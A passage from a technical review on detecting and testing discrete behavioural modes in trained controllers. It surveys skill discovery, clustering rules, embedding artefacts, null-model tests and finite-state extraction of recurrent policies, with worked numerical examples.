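where n is the average number of options started per recording and H(z) is the entropy of the choice of option. With the penalty, 90% of the boundaries were true ones, and the method found 94% of those that existed. It still needed the three-step minimum during training, because one-step options were a trap that the optimisation had trouble leaving.

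One of the paper's simpler datasets shows how the penalty works. Each sequence has 18 frames, made up of six patterns that are each three frames of a single colour. The patterns are yellow 40% of the time, blue 40% and green 20%, so the entropy of one choice is about 1.05 nats. Using one option per pattern gives a penalty of 6 × 1.05 ≈ 6.3 nats per sequence, whereas starting a new option at every frame gives 18 × 1.05 ≈ 19 nats.

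The penalty does much less to prevent options that are too long. There are 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences, and a model with one option for each of them would start only one option per sequence. The entropy of that choice is again 6.3 nats, so the penalty is the same. In practice, a limit on the number of options rules this out. A full measure of description length would also include the size of the model, which Jiang and colleagues leave to future work.

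### Letting the data set the number of options

Villecroze and colleagues try to avoid fixing the number of options in advance. They assume that there are infinitely many, most of them very rare, and describe their frequencies by repeatedly breaking a stick of length 1:

βₖ = β′ₖ Πₗ (1 − β′ₗ), with l running over the earlier options.

Here β′ₖ is the fraction of the remaining stick that option k receives. If every fraction were one half, the frequencies would be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The algorithm estimates the fractions from the recordings.

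A computer cannot train infinitely many policies, so the algorithm starts with a few and adds more. At regular intervals it computes each option's usage, which is the share of recorded steps where that option's policy gives the recorded action a higher probability than any other option's policy does. If every option's usage is at least δ/K, where K is the current number of options and δ is a setting below 1, the algorithm adds another option. Otherwise, it treats any option below that level as a spare and adds none.

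In a test where an agent had to remember one of several messages and repeat it four steps later, the algorithm found about one option per message plus one spare, as intended. Villecroze and colleagues then applied it to recordings of trained Atari agents, which is close to what an analyst of a finished controller would do. They judged the options by giving them to a new agent as extra actions and measuring its score. In most games, the number of options the algorithm chose worked about as well as the best number found by trial and error. This suggests that the algorithm can choose a useful number of options, but it does not show that the original agents had that many ways of responding.

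The stopping rule could miss rare modes. With ten options and δ = 0.5, the threshold is 5% of steps, so an emergency mode that is active 1% of the time would count as a spare, and the algorithm would stop looking for others. Villecroze and colleagues also reward the model for using all its options equally, because it otherwise tended to get stuck with too few, but real modes may not be equally common. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) sets a maximum number of skills and afterwards keeps only the frequently used ones, which would discard the emergency mode.

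All these methods also assume that exactly one option is active at a time. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* drops this assumption and models the policy as

π(a | s) ∝ exp(φ(s, a)·u(t)),

where φ is a set of shared motifs and u(t) contains their weights at time t. A mouse grooming its side might combine a grooming motif with a turning motif. Fitting such a model could be a useful check on a set of options. If the weights drift slowly across a supposed boundary, the options are probably slices of a continuous change.

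### Training skills to be distinguishable

Skills can also be discovered without recordings. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduces DIAYN, which trains a policy π(a | s, z) without any task reward. The algorithm draws a skill number z at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. It trains the policy so that an observer could work out z from the states the agent visits.

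Let S, A and Z be the state, action and skill. H(X) is the entropy of X, and the mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces it. DIAYN maximises

F = I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S).

The first term makes the skill show in the states. The second favours varied actions. The third discourages skills that differ in their actions without any visible effect, such as gripping a cup harder when the cup does not move. By definition,

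I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

I(A; Z | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z).

Substituting these makes H(A | S) cancel, which leaves

F = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z).

Drawing all skills with equal probability fixes H(Z) at its maximum. The last term is the randomness of each skill's actions, which the underlying learning algorithm already rewards. The middle term depends on p(z | s), the true probability of each skill given the state, which is hard to compute. DIAYN therefore trains a second network, the discriminator q(z | s), to guess the skill. On average log q cannot exceed log p, so using q gives a lower bound on F, and the policy can raise that bound by collecting the reward

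r = log q(z | s) − log p(z).

With ten equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.1. The reward is 0 when the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.1 (chance level), ln 9 ≈ 2.20 when it gives 0.9, and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 when it gives 1.

On HalfCheetah this produced running forwards and backwards at several speeds, flips and falling over. However, two skills may not differ in any important way, because a slight difference in states is enough to make them distinguishable. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the random actions to push skills further apart.

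Their own analysis of a square grid shows that such skills may have little to do with modes. With two skills, a nearly optimal solution is for one to wander at random in the top half and the other in the bottom half. Both skills follow practically the same rule, except that each turns back at the border between the halves. They are regions of state space, and the objective does not favour this division over one into left and right halves.

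Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, address a related weakness. Skills trained with mutual information often turn out simple and static, and the reward above suggests why: once the discriminator is 90% sure, moving further away from the other skills gains at most 0.1 per step. METRA replaces mutual information with a measure that takes distance into account, where the distance between two states is the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. In practice it maximises

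Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))·z, subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for states one step apart.

The algorithm learns the function φ together with the policy. φ turns a state into a short vector, and z is now a direction. The intermediate terms in the sum cancel, leaving (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z, the distance travelled in direction z. A skill that twitches on the spot gets almost no reward, while one that keeps going for 200 steps can get up to 200 if z has length 1. Park and colleagues were the first to get varied walking and running from camera images alone in two standard simulated robots, a quadruped and a humanoid.

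METRA's skills are more useful than static poses, but they are a poor guide to modes. If z can point in any direction, no natural boundary separates "run north" from "run north-east". METRA's objective also doesn't reward separating the cart's strong and weak centring forces if both eventually bring it to the same place.

### Borrowing skills to label another controller

Neither DIAYN nor METRA takes a finished controller as input, so the controller in service plays no part in producing the skills. An analyst who runs DIAYN on a simulated copy of a machine chooses the number of skills, and the training objective determines how they differ. The skills also have no exit conditions, since each one lasts a whole episode during training. When Eysenbach and colleagues later combined skills to solve longer tasks, another network picked a skill at fixed intervals, every 10 steps for HalfCheetah and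 every 100 for a four-legged robot.

A controller that uses such skills in operation is an exception, because its z is an explicit mode setting that a display could show directly.

The skills can still provide a vocabulary for describing another controller on the same machine. Eysenbach and colleagues used the discriminator to find the skill most likely to have produced an expert's recorded states,

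ẑ = argmax_z Πₜ q(z | sₜ),

and then ran that skill to imitate the expert. This worked for three HalfCheetah behaviours (standing upright, flipping and falling on its face) but failed for a handstand. The formula returned a label for the handstand too, because some skill always scores highest.

To label a controller in service, an analyst would have to apply the formula to short windows, so that the label could change during a run, and allow "none of these" as an answer. A sensible way to decide when to give that answer would be to run the chosen skill from the same state and compare its path with the controller's. The labels would describe what the behaviour looks like, for example "resembles running backwards". They could not show that the controller had changed its rule, because the discriminator takes only states as input.

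An analyst can make the vocabulary less arbitrary by choosing the discriminator's inputs. Eysenbach and colleagues also trained a version whose discriminator received only the robot's centre of mass, which produced skills that differ in where the robot goes. An analyst could similarly restrict the inputs to variables that operators watch, such as altitude and speed, but this would build the operators' view into the labels from the start.

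### Subgoals in a network's activations

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) provides the best recent evidence that a trained network can contain option-like structure. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured squares in a set order. One environment was a grid world, and in the other the agent was a simulated four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. The recordings of the experts did not include the current subgoal, meaning the colour or pair of colours the agent was heading for.

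A subgoal of this kind is a mode in the strict sense. From the same position, with the same squares around it, an agent moves one way if it is heading for red and another if it is heading for blue, and it keeps heading for that colour until it arrives.

The researchers first tested whether the grid-world network's activations contained the subgoal by training a linear classifier to predict it from them, using the true labels. The classifier's accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% midway through the network. Guessing among the four subgoals would give roughly 25%. Perfect accuracy is impossible because the first steps towards two different squares are often the same. The classifier became more confident in the correct subgoal as the agent went on.

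They then removed the labels and attached a second network, the metacontroller, to the middle of the first, whose weights they froze. The metacontroller reads the activations e and changes them by a linear rule,

e ← e + U e,

where the matrix U depends on a code z. A gate β between 0 and 1 controls when the code changes:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁.

When the gate β is 0, the old code stays, and when β is 1, a newly proposed code, z̃, replaces it. In options terms, the code selects the policy and the gate is the termination rule. Training rewards the metacontroller for improving the prediction of the next action and penalises it for passing too much information through the code.

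The gate stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to about 1 when the subgoal changed, although it was not explicitly constrained to switch rarely. Kobayashi and colleagues call the resulting segmentation essentially perfect. They illustrate it with three runs from each environment, and in a further analysis they checked the alignment by hand, so an agreement score over many runs would strengthen the claim.

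They also tested the codes by collecting those that had been active when the robot reached a certain colour, then forcing one of them on partway through new runs with different layouts. The robot reached the intended colour 36% of the time, up from 23% without the code. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes therefore affect behaviour in the expected direction, but most attempts still failed.

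Freezing the first network was essential. When both networks were trained together, the gate usually opened once at the start and never again, so a single option did everything. Presumably a network that is free to change can learn to store the plan for a whole run in one code. The need for freezing is encouraging for analysts, who would normally leave a finished controller's weights unchanged anyway.

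The method would face some obstacles on a real controller. It worked less well when the demonstrations were noisier. The encoder that proposes new codes uses the whole recording, including the future, so in this form the method can label past runs but cannot identify the active mode during a run. Every expert in the study had subgoals by design, so the experiments don't show whether the gate would stay shut for a controller with only one mode.

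## Deciding how many modes there are, and whether there are any

Kobayashi and colleagues knew that their agents had subgoals, but an analyst studying a controller in service doesn't know in advance whether it has more than one mode. Most clustering algorithms will divide its recordings even if it has only one, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing the number of clusters and some evidence that there is more than one.

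### Rules for choosing the number

Adding clusters nearly always improves the fit, so quality of fit can't determine the number of modes. A common workaround is to plot the fitting error against the number of clusters and look for an "elbow" where the improvement slows. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) shows that these plots look much the same whether the data have three clear clusters or none.

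The silhouette rule uses distances. For each point, a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster, b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster, and the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The rule picks the k with the highest average score. It assumes that clusters are compact and far apart, and it can never select k = 1, because b is undefined when there is only one cluster. Yasui and colleagues' transition-entropy rule has a similar limitation, since a single cluster would always score a perfect 0, and they began their search at two.

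Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed the gap statistic, which compares the fit with what clustering would achieve on data without clusters:

Gap(k) = E[log W′ₖ] − log Wₖ.

Here Wₖ is the sum of squared distances within clusters, and W′ₖ is the same sum for simulated reference data, usually scattered evenly over the same range. The rule picks the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the gap for k + 1, allowing for simulation error. It can return k = 1, but it assumes that data without clusters are scattered evenly, whereas a controller without modes produces smooth paths.

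Information criteria charge for each extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L,

where p is the number of parameters, n the number of points and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The lowest value wins. The BIC assumes that the analyst has chosen the right shape for a cluster. It also treats the points as independent, although consecutive time steps are nearly copies of each other. Recording the same run at twice the rate roughly doubles ln L but hardly changes ln n, which tilts the choice towards more clusters.

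Two of these rules can give different answers even on a tiny dataset. Suppose a robot's speed at six moments is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres per second. The BIC figures below are for a model in which each reading belongs to one cluster and all clusters have the same spread.

| Number of clusters | Average silhouette (higher is better) | BIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undefined | 27.0 |
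| 2 | 0.51 | 30.1 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 32.6 |

The silhouette picks two clusters, "slow" and "fast", although the speeds are evenly spaced. The BIC picks one.

Schubert got similar disagreements on larger artificial datasets. For a single round cloud of points, the silhouette chose three clusters, while the gap statistic and the BIC chose one. For evenly scattered points, the silhouette chose four and a corrected BIC chose one. The gap statistic chose 14 in one test and 21 in another, even though it uses evenly scattered points as its reference for unclustered data. Its answer also changed with the random seed. Overlap between clusters also makes the right number harder to find. In *A Deterministic Information Bottleneck Method for Clustering Mixed-Type Data* (2024), a variant of the gap statistic found it in 80% of cases with well-separated clusters but only 25% with moderate overlap.

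The eigenvalue gap, which Rishav and colleagues used, comes from spectral clustering. If the points fell into k groups with no links between them, k eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the links would be zero. A jump after the first k small eigenvalues therefore suggests k clusters. According to *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007), this works well for pronounced clusters, but when groups overlap, the eigenvalues rise gradually without a clear jump. The number of clusters found also depends on how the analyst links the points. If each point is linked to too few neighbours, the graph breaks into pieces and each piece counts as a cluster.

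A Dirichlet process prior, as in Cui and colleagues' mixture model, avoids fixing the number of modes in advance, but the number it infers can be wrong. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, proved that when such a model is applied to points from a single Gaussian, the probability it gives to "one cluster" falls to 0 as the number of points grows.

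The prior explains much of this. In their example, the prior probability that all n points share a cluster is 1/n, and the probability that any one point sits alone while the rest share a cluster is almost the same, 1/(n − 1). For 1,000 points, the prior makes two clusters about 7.5 times as probable as one when all the ways to split the points in two are counted, and this ratio keeps growing with n. The data provide only weak evidence against a small extra cluster.

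In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison show that the estimated number of clusters also fails to converge to the true number for many other cluster shapes, including Gaussians in several dimensions. They recommend putting a prior directly on the number of clusters. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) discusses other remedies, such as merging or removing extra clusters afterwards, though this could also remove a rare emergency mode.

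### Clusters and gaps that the analysis adds

K-means approximates many points by a few centres, and it does this well even on a continuum. Values spread evenly over an interval of length b have a variance of b²/12. Cutting the interval in half leaves each half with a variance of (b/2)²/12, a quarter as much. Two clusters therefore account for 75% of the variance in data that has no clusters, and three account for 89%. Density-based algorithms can leave evenly spread data unsplit, but a controller that spends more time in some states than in others won't produce evenly spread data.

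Embeddings can make it harder to tell whether modes exist. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) that the same t-SNE map with perfectly separated clusters can come from strongly clustered data or from data with almost no clusters. Adding a constant to every squared distance weakens the clustering but leaves the map unchanged, because it multiplies all of a point's neighbour probabilities by the same factor, which cancels when t-SNE rescales them to sum to 1.

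For example, suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. The silhouette is (3 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the distances to about 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette drops to about 0.04, but the map stays the same.

Bergam and colleagues constructed such datasets deliberately, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular map of hidden activations is wrong. However, distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, and t-SNE is least reliable when they are. The researchers also produced the opposite error by adding one point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters, which made the clusters disappear from the map.

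Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, trace false gaps to jumps in the mapping. They moved an extra point gradually from the centre of one group of points to the centre of another that overlapped it, and its best position on the t-SNE map sometimes jumped. Points from the overlap therefore end up in one cluster or the other, and a reader of the map can't see how ambiguous they are. t-SNE also breaks unclustered data into small clusters when the perplexity (the effective number of neighbours per point) is low. PCA has no such jumps. PaCMAP belongs to the same family as t-SNE and UMAP, so some of the 42 Mountain Car clusters could have arisen in a similar way.

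Clusters that persist when the embedding is rerun may still reflect noise. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters change from run to run on some datasets, but that on others the maps are extremely stable even though they fit noise. A quick safeguard is to compute the silhouette of the proposed clusters in the original activations as well as on the map. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that researchers also commonly interpret distances between clusters on plots that do not preserve those distances.

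### Testing against a controller that cannot switch

A more demanding check is to run the entire analysis on data with no modes. Hlinka and Hadrava (2015), in *On the danger of detecting network states in white noise*, did this for a published study of brain recordings that had reported states lasting around 100 milliseconds. They generated 100 samples of noise with 20 channels each, filtered them, measured the synchrony between channels and clustered the time points with k-means, which they had to use in place of the original clustering algorithm. The noise appeared to switch between states on the same time scale as the brain, and the durations varied with the filter in the same way. The result doesn't disprove the brain states, as they note, but it does show that the durations were poor evidence for them.

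An analyst of controllers can do better than noise, because it is possible to build a controller that doesn't switch:

1. Fit one smooth rule to all the recorded actions, such as a = −Kx or a small network with a penalty on abrupt changes.
2. Run this rule on the same simulated machine, with the same starting states, disturbances and number of rollouts.
3. Repeat every step of the original analysis, including the scaling, the embedding and the choice of the number of clusters.
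4. Compute a statistic chosen in advance, such as the average silhouette or the average dwell time.
5. Repeat with new rollout seeds, and count how often the smooth controller scores at least as high as the real one.

If m of N simulations do so, the p-value is (m + 1)/(N + 1). For example, 3 of 199 gives a p-value of 0.02. If the analysis uses hidden activations, the simulations of the smooth rule need them too, so the analyst can train a network of the original size to imitate the rule.

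The third step rules out settings chosen by eye, since nobody will judge 199 plots impartially.

Whether a test finds distinct states can depend on the statistic used. *A method for reconstruction of interpretable brain networks from transient synchronization* compared real brain scans with stationary data that had the same correlations. The patterns in the clusters were nearly the same, which alone would have suggested that there were no distinct states. But a measure of cluster quality differed, suggesting that there were.

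The hardest choice is how flexible the smooth rule should be. *Temporal meta-states are associated with differential patterns of dynamic connectivity* (2016) used a linear model without switching as the comparison. All 2,500 simulations gave one cluster, while the real scans gave two. That is a clear result, but a similar result for a controller would only rule out a single linear rule. A policy that computes a = −x³ everywhere could fail the same test without ever switching.

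Too much flexibility causes the opposite problem. *Resting-State fMRI Dynamics and Null Models* objects that simulations modelled on real recordings may already contain the effect the researcher is looking for. Similarly, a network that imitates every action perfectly will also copy any switching. The analyst therefore has to say how abrupt a change must be to count as a switch. Reporting the result for several levels of smoothness would be sensible.

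### Loops in the memory of recurrent policies

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, provide evidence both for separate modes and for a continuum. They trained three types of recurrent network with two training methods on mazes and simple video games. In the maze task, the agent saw only the 3 by 3 block of squares around it on a 10 by 10 grid. Whenever it reached the goal, it went back to the start of the same maze but kept its hidden state. A trained agent typically explored at first and then repeated an efficient route.

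Once the route settled, so did the hidden state, which traced the same closed loop in every episode. Li and colleagues identify these loops as limit cycles, meaning closed paths to which a system returns after a small disturbance. They tested this by running two almost identical copies and tracking the distance δ between them:

λ = average of ln(δₜ₊₁/δₜ).

A negative λ means the copies converge. It was mostly negative for trained networks and positive for random ones. In the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies or prey keep moving, some disturbed agents took much longer to return to a loop.

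The resets help to explain the loops, because an agent that repeats a route receives the same observations each time. Suppose each update multiplies differences between hidden states by 0.95. After a 50-step episode, only about 8% of a difference remains (0.95⁵⁰), so the hidden state soon repeats along with the observations. A loop by itself is therefore weak evidence of a mode, and the points along it are phases. If a policy has several loops, the whole loops are better candidates for modes.

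Li and colleagues looked for further loops by starting one policy from 100,000 random hidden states and feeding it a fixed, repeating sequence of observations. The policy settled into many different loops. In most of them, it chose actions that would not have led to those observations, so the loop could not continue in a real maze. The loops that could continue formed separate, tight clusters.

They then compared loops across tasks, using 20,000 loops for each combination of task, network and training method. They turned each route into an image that was brightest along the path, and represented each loop by its average hidden state. Canonical correlation analysis looks for a direction u in the hidden states x and a direction v in the images y that make

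corr(u·x, v·y)

as large as possible, then looks for further pairs. The correlation stayed above 0.7 for all ten pairs. Distances between loops also matched distances between routes, with correlations of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 in three settings. Similar routes had similar loops.

The control used random hidden states that would produce the same actions, and the correlations fell sharply after three pairs. This rules out the actions alone as the explanation. But these random states did not depend on the observations, which are also similar when an agent takes similar routes. An untrained recurrent network fed the same observations would have been a stricter comparison.

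The last experiment tested whether the part of the hidden state that correlates with behaviour also affects it. Li and colleagues took a hidden state from a settled loop and gave it to an agent at the start of an episode. Agents with an empty memory usually needed about 250 steps to settle on the best route, while those given this state needed about 50. The number stayed at about 50 when they randomised everything except the correlated part, and returned to about 250 when they randomised only that part. They ran this test only in the maze, with a network trained by evolution strategies, but it is strong evidence that this part of the memory holds the route.

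Separate loops would support discrete modes. A disturbed agent returns to its loop, and most of the loops in between are not self-sustaining, so a boundary between two loops would mark a real difference in what the controller does next. The comparison across tasks is evidence against discrete modes. Route length and direction vary smoothly across the 20,000 loops, and Li and colleagues suggest that the policy adapts by moving along a continuous surface. K-means would divide that surface into "short routes" and "long routes", but the position of the boundary would be partly the analyst's choice.

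Both could be true, because the separate clusters came from one fixed sequence of observations, while the smooth family came from many different tasks. The policy may have a few stable behaviours in any one maze that change gradually from maze to maze. Starting the agent from hidden states halfway between two loops would test whether the modes are discrete. They would be if it always ended up in one loop or the other, but not if it settled on something in between. All these tasks had episodes and resets, and Li and colleagues expect that controllers running continuously may behave differently.

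### Alternatives to hard clusters

An analyst can get membership probabilities from a mixture model, but also from an algorithm that gives hard labels. Afrifa-Yamoah (2026), in *Clustering trajectories of modelled estimates*, did the latter for heart disease rates in 201 countries from 1990 to 2023, by randomly shifting the estimates within their published uncertainty and clustering them again, 1,000 times. A country's membership probability is the share of repeats in which it is placed in its original cluster. Three clusters were best by the gap statistic, but one had a median probability of only 0.70, and Afrifa-Yamoah kept two, partly for stability. One group, of 78 countries, had stalled progress, and the other, of 92, had steadily falling rates. The remaining 31 countries stayed unassigned because their probabilities were below 0.70. A display for operators could likewise show "uncertain"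 at moments when the membership probabilities are low.

Probabilities from a mixture model need more care because the model assumes the clusters exist. For the six robot speeds, two Gaussians centred on 1 and 4 with the spread used above would give a speed of 2 a 90% probability of belonging to the slow cluster, even though the data have no gap.

When the behaviour varies smoothly, it is often better to report a position on a scale than a mode label. If the cart's centring force weakens gradually from k = 1 to k = 0.1, the supervisor learns more from a gauge showing k than from a label that flips from "strong" to "weak" at 0.5. Li and colleagues' canonical directions could provide similar scales, one for route length and another for direction. The supervisor should be able to understand what the scale means, so a raw t-SNE coordinate is unsuitable.

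The analyst can also report no evidence of separate modes, but this means little unless the method would have found modes if they existed. *Resting-State fMRI Dynamics and Null Models* reports that simulations with and without real changes produced very similar "states", so that analysis could hardly have distinguished the two cases. To test the method, the analyst can build a controller that does switch, for instance by cutting k to a tenth for 5% of the time, and count how often the pipeline finds the switch. If it finds the switch in 95 of 100 trials and finds nothing in the real controller, modes of that size are unlikely. If it finds the switch in only 20, the question remains open.

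## Testing whether the controller acts differently in each mode

Two clusters of activations may be far apart only because the controller received different inputs, as it does when the cart is on the left or right of its track. To show that the clusters are modes, an analyst has to show that the controller maps inputs to actions differently in each one.

An analyst can test whether the controller acts differently in each mode in three ways, from weakest to strongest: check whether the mode label improves predictions of the action when the observation is already known, check whether the controller responds differently to the same input in the two modes, and move its internal state from one mode to the other to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

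### Predicting the action from the label

The value of the label is the conditional mutual information

I(A; M | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, M),

where A is the action, M the mode label and O the observation. H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows only the observation, and H(A | O, M) is the uncertainty for someone who also knows the label.

If the cart spends equal time on each side, the labels "left" and "right" give 1 bit of information about the direction of the force. But the position already determines the force, so H(A | O) is 0 and the labels add no further information.

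A simplified autothrottle gives a different result. Suppose it is in HOLD half the time, regardless of airspeed, and the airspeed is too low on 10% of steps.

| Mode | Airspeed too low (10% of steps) | Airspeed high enough (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling speed | Adds power | Leaves power at idle |
| HOLD | Leaves power at idle | Leaves power at idle |

When the airspeed is too low, two actions are equally likely if the mode is unknown, and knowing the mode removes that one bit of uncertainty. At other times there is no uncertainty to remove. The conditional mutual information is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 bits. This average is small even though the mode determines the action at low airspeed, so it helps to compute the value for each range of observations as well.

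With continuous data, the analyst can train one model to predict the action from the observation and another to predict it from the observation and the label. The average of

log₂ p(a | o, m) − log₂ p(a | o)

on rollouts that neither model has seen estimates the information in the label. The first model must be flexible enough to fit a single curved rule such as a = −x³, or a label for the region will seem informative. The label must also not contain the answer, as it would if the clustering had used the current action.

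Researchers who study animals have a model built around the same idea. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes the GLM-HMM, a hidden Markov model in which each label has its own rule from inputs to choices. For a choice between left and right, the rule is typically

P(right | x, z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_z·x)),

where x contains the inputs and w_z the weights for label z. *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis* applies it to mice that had to choose the side with more cues. The inputs also included the previous choice and its reward, so a mere habit of repeating choices would not require a separate label. The researchers compared numbers of labels by how well the model predicted choices in held-out sessions. An analyst could use the same model for a controller with discrete actions.

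Earlier work on robots did not condition on the observation. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained decision trees to predict each unit's output from the robot's state. They treated each path through a tree as a strategy and measured the mutual information between units and strategies. In HalfCheetah, one unit followed the gait cycle and another peaked when the robot was about to lose its balance. This could help detect failures, but the state determines the path, so the strategy label adds no information once the state is known.

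For a policy without memory or randomness, the conditional mutual information is 0 for every partition, including both partitions of Mountain Car. The analyst can instead test whether a separate simple rule for each mode predicts the policy's actions better than a single simple rule for all modes.

The calculation can also miss a mode that has no effect yet. In an example from *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), an early cue determines which of two grasps and which of two placements to use. Immediately after the cue, every expert waits in the same way, so the cue does not help predict the current action. The policy must still remember 2 bits until the grasp and then 1 bit until the placement. The analyst can catch such modes by testing whether the current label helps predict later actions, given the observations at those times.

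### Giving both modes the same input

Giving the controller the same observation in both modes is a more direct test than using a prediction model, which can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. If the policy is recurrent, the analyst can save a hidden state from each mode, h₁ and h₂, and compare π(o, h₁) with π(o, h₂) for an observation o. Repeating this with many saved states from each mode shows whether the responses differ more between modes than within them.

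The inputs need to cover a wide range, because different modes can produce the same action for some inputs. If the cart's k is 1 in one mode and 0.1 in the other, the forces at x = 2 are −2 and −0.2, but at x = 0 both are 0. An analyst who has only recordings can compare the controller's actions on nearly identical observations from different modes, but there may be few or no such observations if the modes occur in different conditions.

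With a memoryless policy, the analyst can instead make the same small change to one input in both regions and compare how much the action changes. For example, they could add 0.1 radians to a lander's tilt near the ground and higher up. Repeating this at points between the regions shows whether the response changes abruptly or gradually.

Comparing a controller's actions across clusters is easier, but it is weaker evidence unless the inputs match. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds a small controller to a language model whose weights stay fixed. After each reasoning step, the controller receives four numbers computed from the model's internals: how concentrated its internal structure is, how far its state is moving, how consistently it is moving, and how uncertain its predictions are. The controller then selects which earlier steps the model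 should keep using and decides whether to stop.

Gong and colleagues clustered these four-number states and measured three things in each cluster: how many earlier steps the controller kept, where in the reasoning those steps came from, and how likely it was to stop. The resulting profiles differed between the four clusters. They named the clusters only afterwards, using labels such as "early-anchor" and "sparse-retrieval", and they state that the evidence is in the profiles, not the names. This is better practice than naming clusters by how they look.

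The different stopping profiles still do not show that the controller follows different rules in each cluster. It decides whether to stop using a single linear function of the same four numbers that define the clusters, so clusters in different places can easily have different stopping probabilities under the same rule. The way it selects earlier steps is a better candidate for a difference in rules, because the selection depends on those steps as well as on the four numbers. A matched test would give the controller the same earlier steps with states from two clusters and compare its selections.

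### Reducing a policy's memory to the states that matter

Earlier work on recurrent policies tried to discard internal differences that don't affect behaviour. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) trained one autoencoder on a policy's hidden states and another on the features it extracts from observations. The middle units of both autoencoders could output only −1, 0 or 1, which turned the continuous values into a finite set of codes. The researchers inserted the autoencoders into the policy and, where performance dropped, trained the combined network to match the original policy's action probabilities.

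Koul and colleagues recorded which code followed which to build a finite-state machine with one action for each memory state. They then merged equivalent states to get the smallest machine with the same behaviour. The states of this smaller machine are close to modes as Bredereke and Lankenau define them.

In tasks where the correct machine was known and an agent had to infer which of four hidden modes its environment was in, the method recovered the exact minimal machine in 11 of 12 settings. For a policy that played the Atari game Pong perfectly, the method reduced about 380 memory states to three or four. The next state depended only on the screen, so the policy seemed to need no memory. The policies for Bowling and Freeway ignored the screen.

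The extraction can also lose rare behaviour. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to about 400 because the extracted machine did not press the fire button after clearing the first board.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging states made the machines harder to understand, because a single merged state could cover unrelated game situations. They kept the larger, unmerged machines and looked for decision points, which are memory states where the next state depends on the observation. They removed branches one at a time, sending the machine down the most common branch instead, and restored a branch if removing it lowered performance by more than a set tolerance.

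The table gives one of the two machines that they extracted for each of several tasks.

| Task | Memory states | Decision points before pruning | Decision points after pruning | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21, 21 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 3,060, 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 1,820, 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500, 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | −77.1, −80.7 |
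| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 204.9, 197.3 |

No decision points remained in any of the seven Atari games. One Pong machine, for example, entered one of three loops at the start of each round, depending on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Always taking the same loop worked just as well. A cluster analysis might have reported the three loops as different tactics.

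One Pong result suggests that the policy needs no memory, and the other suggests that it needs no observations. Both can be true, probably because these versions of the games have no randomness. If every run is the same, each moment can be identified by either its screen or its place in the sequence, so an analyst cannot tell from recordings which one the policy relies on. Separating the effects of memory and observation therefore requires varied rollouts.

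Pruning also measures the effect on the score, not on the actions. Danesh and colleagues compare the unnecessary branches to a driver who picks one of two equally good routes according to whether the temperature is an odd or even number. Either route gets the driver there on time, but a passenger might still want to know which one the driver will take. A supervisor may likewise need to track a mode that never affects the score.

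Lunar Lander kept most of its decision points, so the observations clearly mattered there. This doesn't show that the controller had 230 modes, because the distance to the ground was usually the most important input at these points, and a single rule can depend on altitude.

### Moving the lunar lander

The most demanding test is to change the controller's internal state and predict what it will do next. Remman and colleagues' lunar lander study comes close to this but does not quite do it. They looked for a sequence of actions that would minimise

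‖b − π_L(x_T)‖,

where x_T is the lander's state at the end of the sequence, π_L(x_T) is the policy's hidden activations in that state, and b is a set of activations recorded in another episode. They planned the actions with a simplified model of the lander's physics, and they removed the simulator's random disturbances. After the planned actions, the policy took over again.

They report four cases, two for each of two policies:

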